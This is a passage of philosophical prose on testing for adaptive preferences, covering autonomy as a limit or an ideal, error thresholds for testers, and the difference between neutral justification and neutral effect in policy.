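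Respect for autonomy can be a limit on what officials do or an ideal for everyone to live up to. As a limit, it requires the official to ask the woman in private and accept her decision. As an ideal, it gives him a reason to doubt her if she gladly leaves the decision to her husband. The ideal is itself a view of the good life, so people who value obedience or tradition can object to it. The limit is less demanding, but the husband may still resent the private interview.

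Tolerance for error is easy to overlook because it can pass for mere caution. A tester can treat a settled preference as adaptive, which is a false alarm, or treat an adaptive preference as settled, which is a miss. If *p* is the probability that the preference is adaptive, *a* is the cost of a false alarm and *m* is the cost of a miss, the expected cost is lower if the tester treats it as adaptive whenever

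> *p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

In the earlier survey example, a woman who changed her answer after the job offer had a 50 per cent chance of having reversed her ranking. If a tester thinks missing an adaptive preference is three times as bad as wrongly finding one, his threshold is 25 per cent and he should treat her preference as adaptive. If another tester thinks wrongly finding one is three times as bad, his threshold is 75 per cent and he should not. The two may reach these opposite conclusions even though they agree about all the evidence and have the same idea of a good life.

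The length of the reference set can reflect the same attitude. With a fixed ranking, adding options never reduces the number of failures, so a tester who fears misses will tend to add them and one who fears false alarms will tend to leave them out. Neither attitude is objectionable in general, because the harm an error does depends on what the official does next. A false alarm does Jayamma little harm if it leads to an afternoon at the moulding course, but it could do her a great deal if it leads the official to ignore her requests.

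### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

People who ask for a neutral test may want a neutral justification or a neutral effect. A choice has a neutral justification if the reasons for it do not assume that some ways of living are better than others. It has a neutral effect if it leaves every way of living as easy to follow and as attractive as before.

Suppose a council opens a nursery because it believes that mothers have the same right to look for work as anyone else. This reason doesn't imply that mothers should take jobs. But if half the women on a street take jobs, those who stay at home will have less company during the day and may be lonelier. The nursery's effect is therefore not neutral. Doing nothing would not have been neutral either, because some women would have stayed at home only for lack of childcare. If no policy can have a neutral effect, the lack of one is not a special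 fault in a reference set.

Voorhoeve's neutrality of judgement concerns how a choice is justified, and it is more achievable. His list includes wealth, so a monk who has given up his possessions counts as worse off in that respect, but the reason for including wealth is not that monks live badly. A neutral justification still depends on values. Someone who thinks a council should promote the true religion will reject neutral justification, and a defender of neutrality can answer him only by appealing to something like fairness or respect.

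Neutral justification also applies to the choice of whose preferences to test. An official might ask whether the women at home would take a town job, but not whether the women with town jobs would stay at home if their husbands earned twice as much. He would then find adaptation only among the women at home, even if the need for money had pushed just as many of the others into work. He may have a good reason to start with the women at home, for instance that the firm used to refuse to hire married women, while nobody ever stopped a woman from staying at home. That reason takes no side on which life is better, but it depends on a view of what the firm owed married women.
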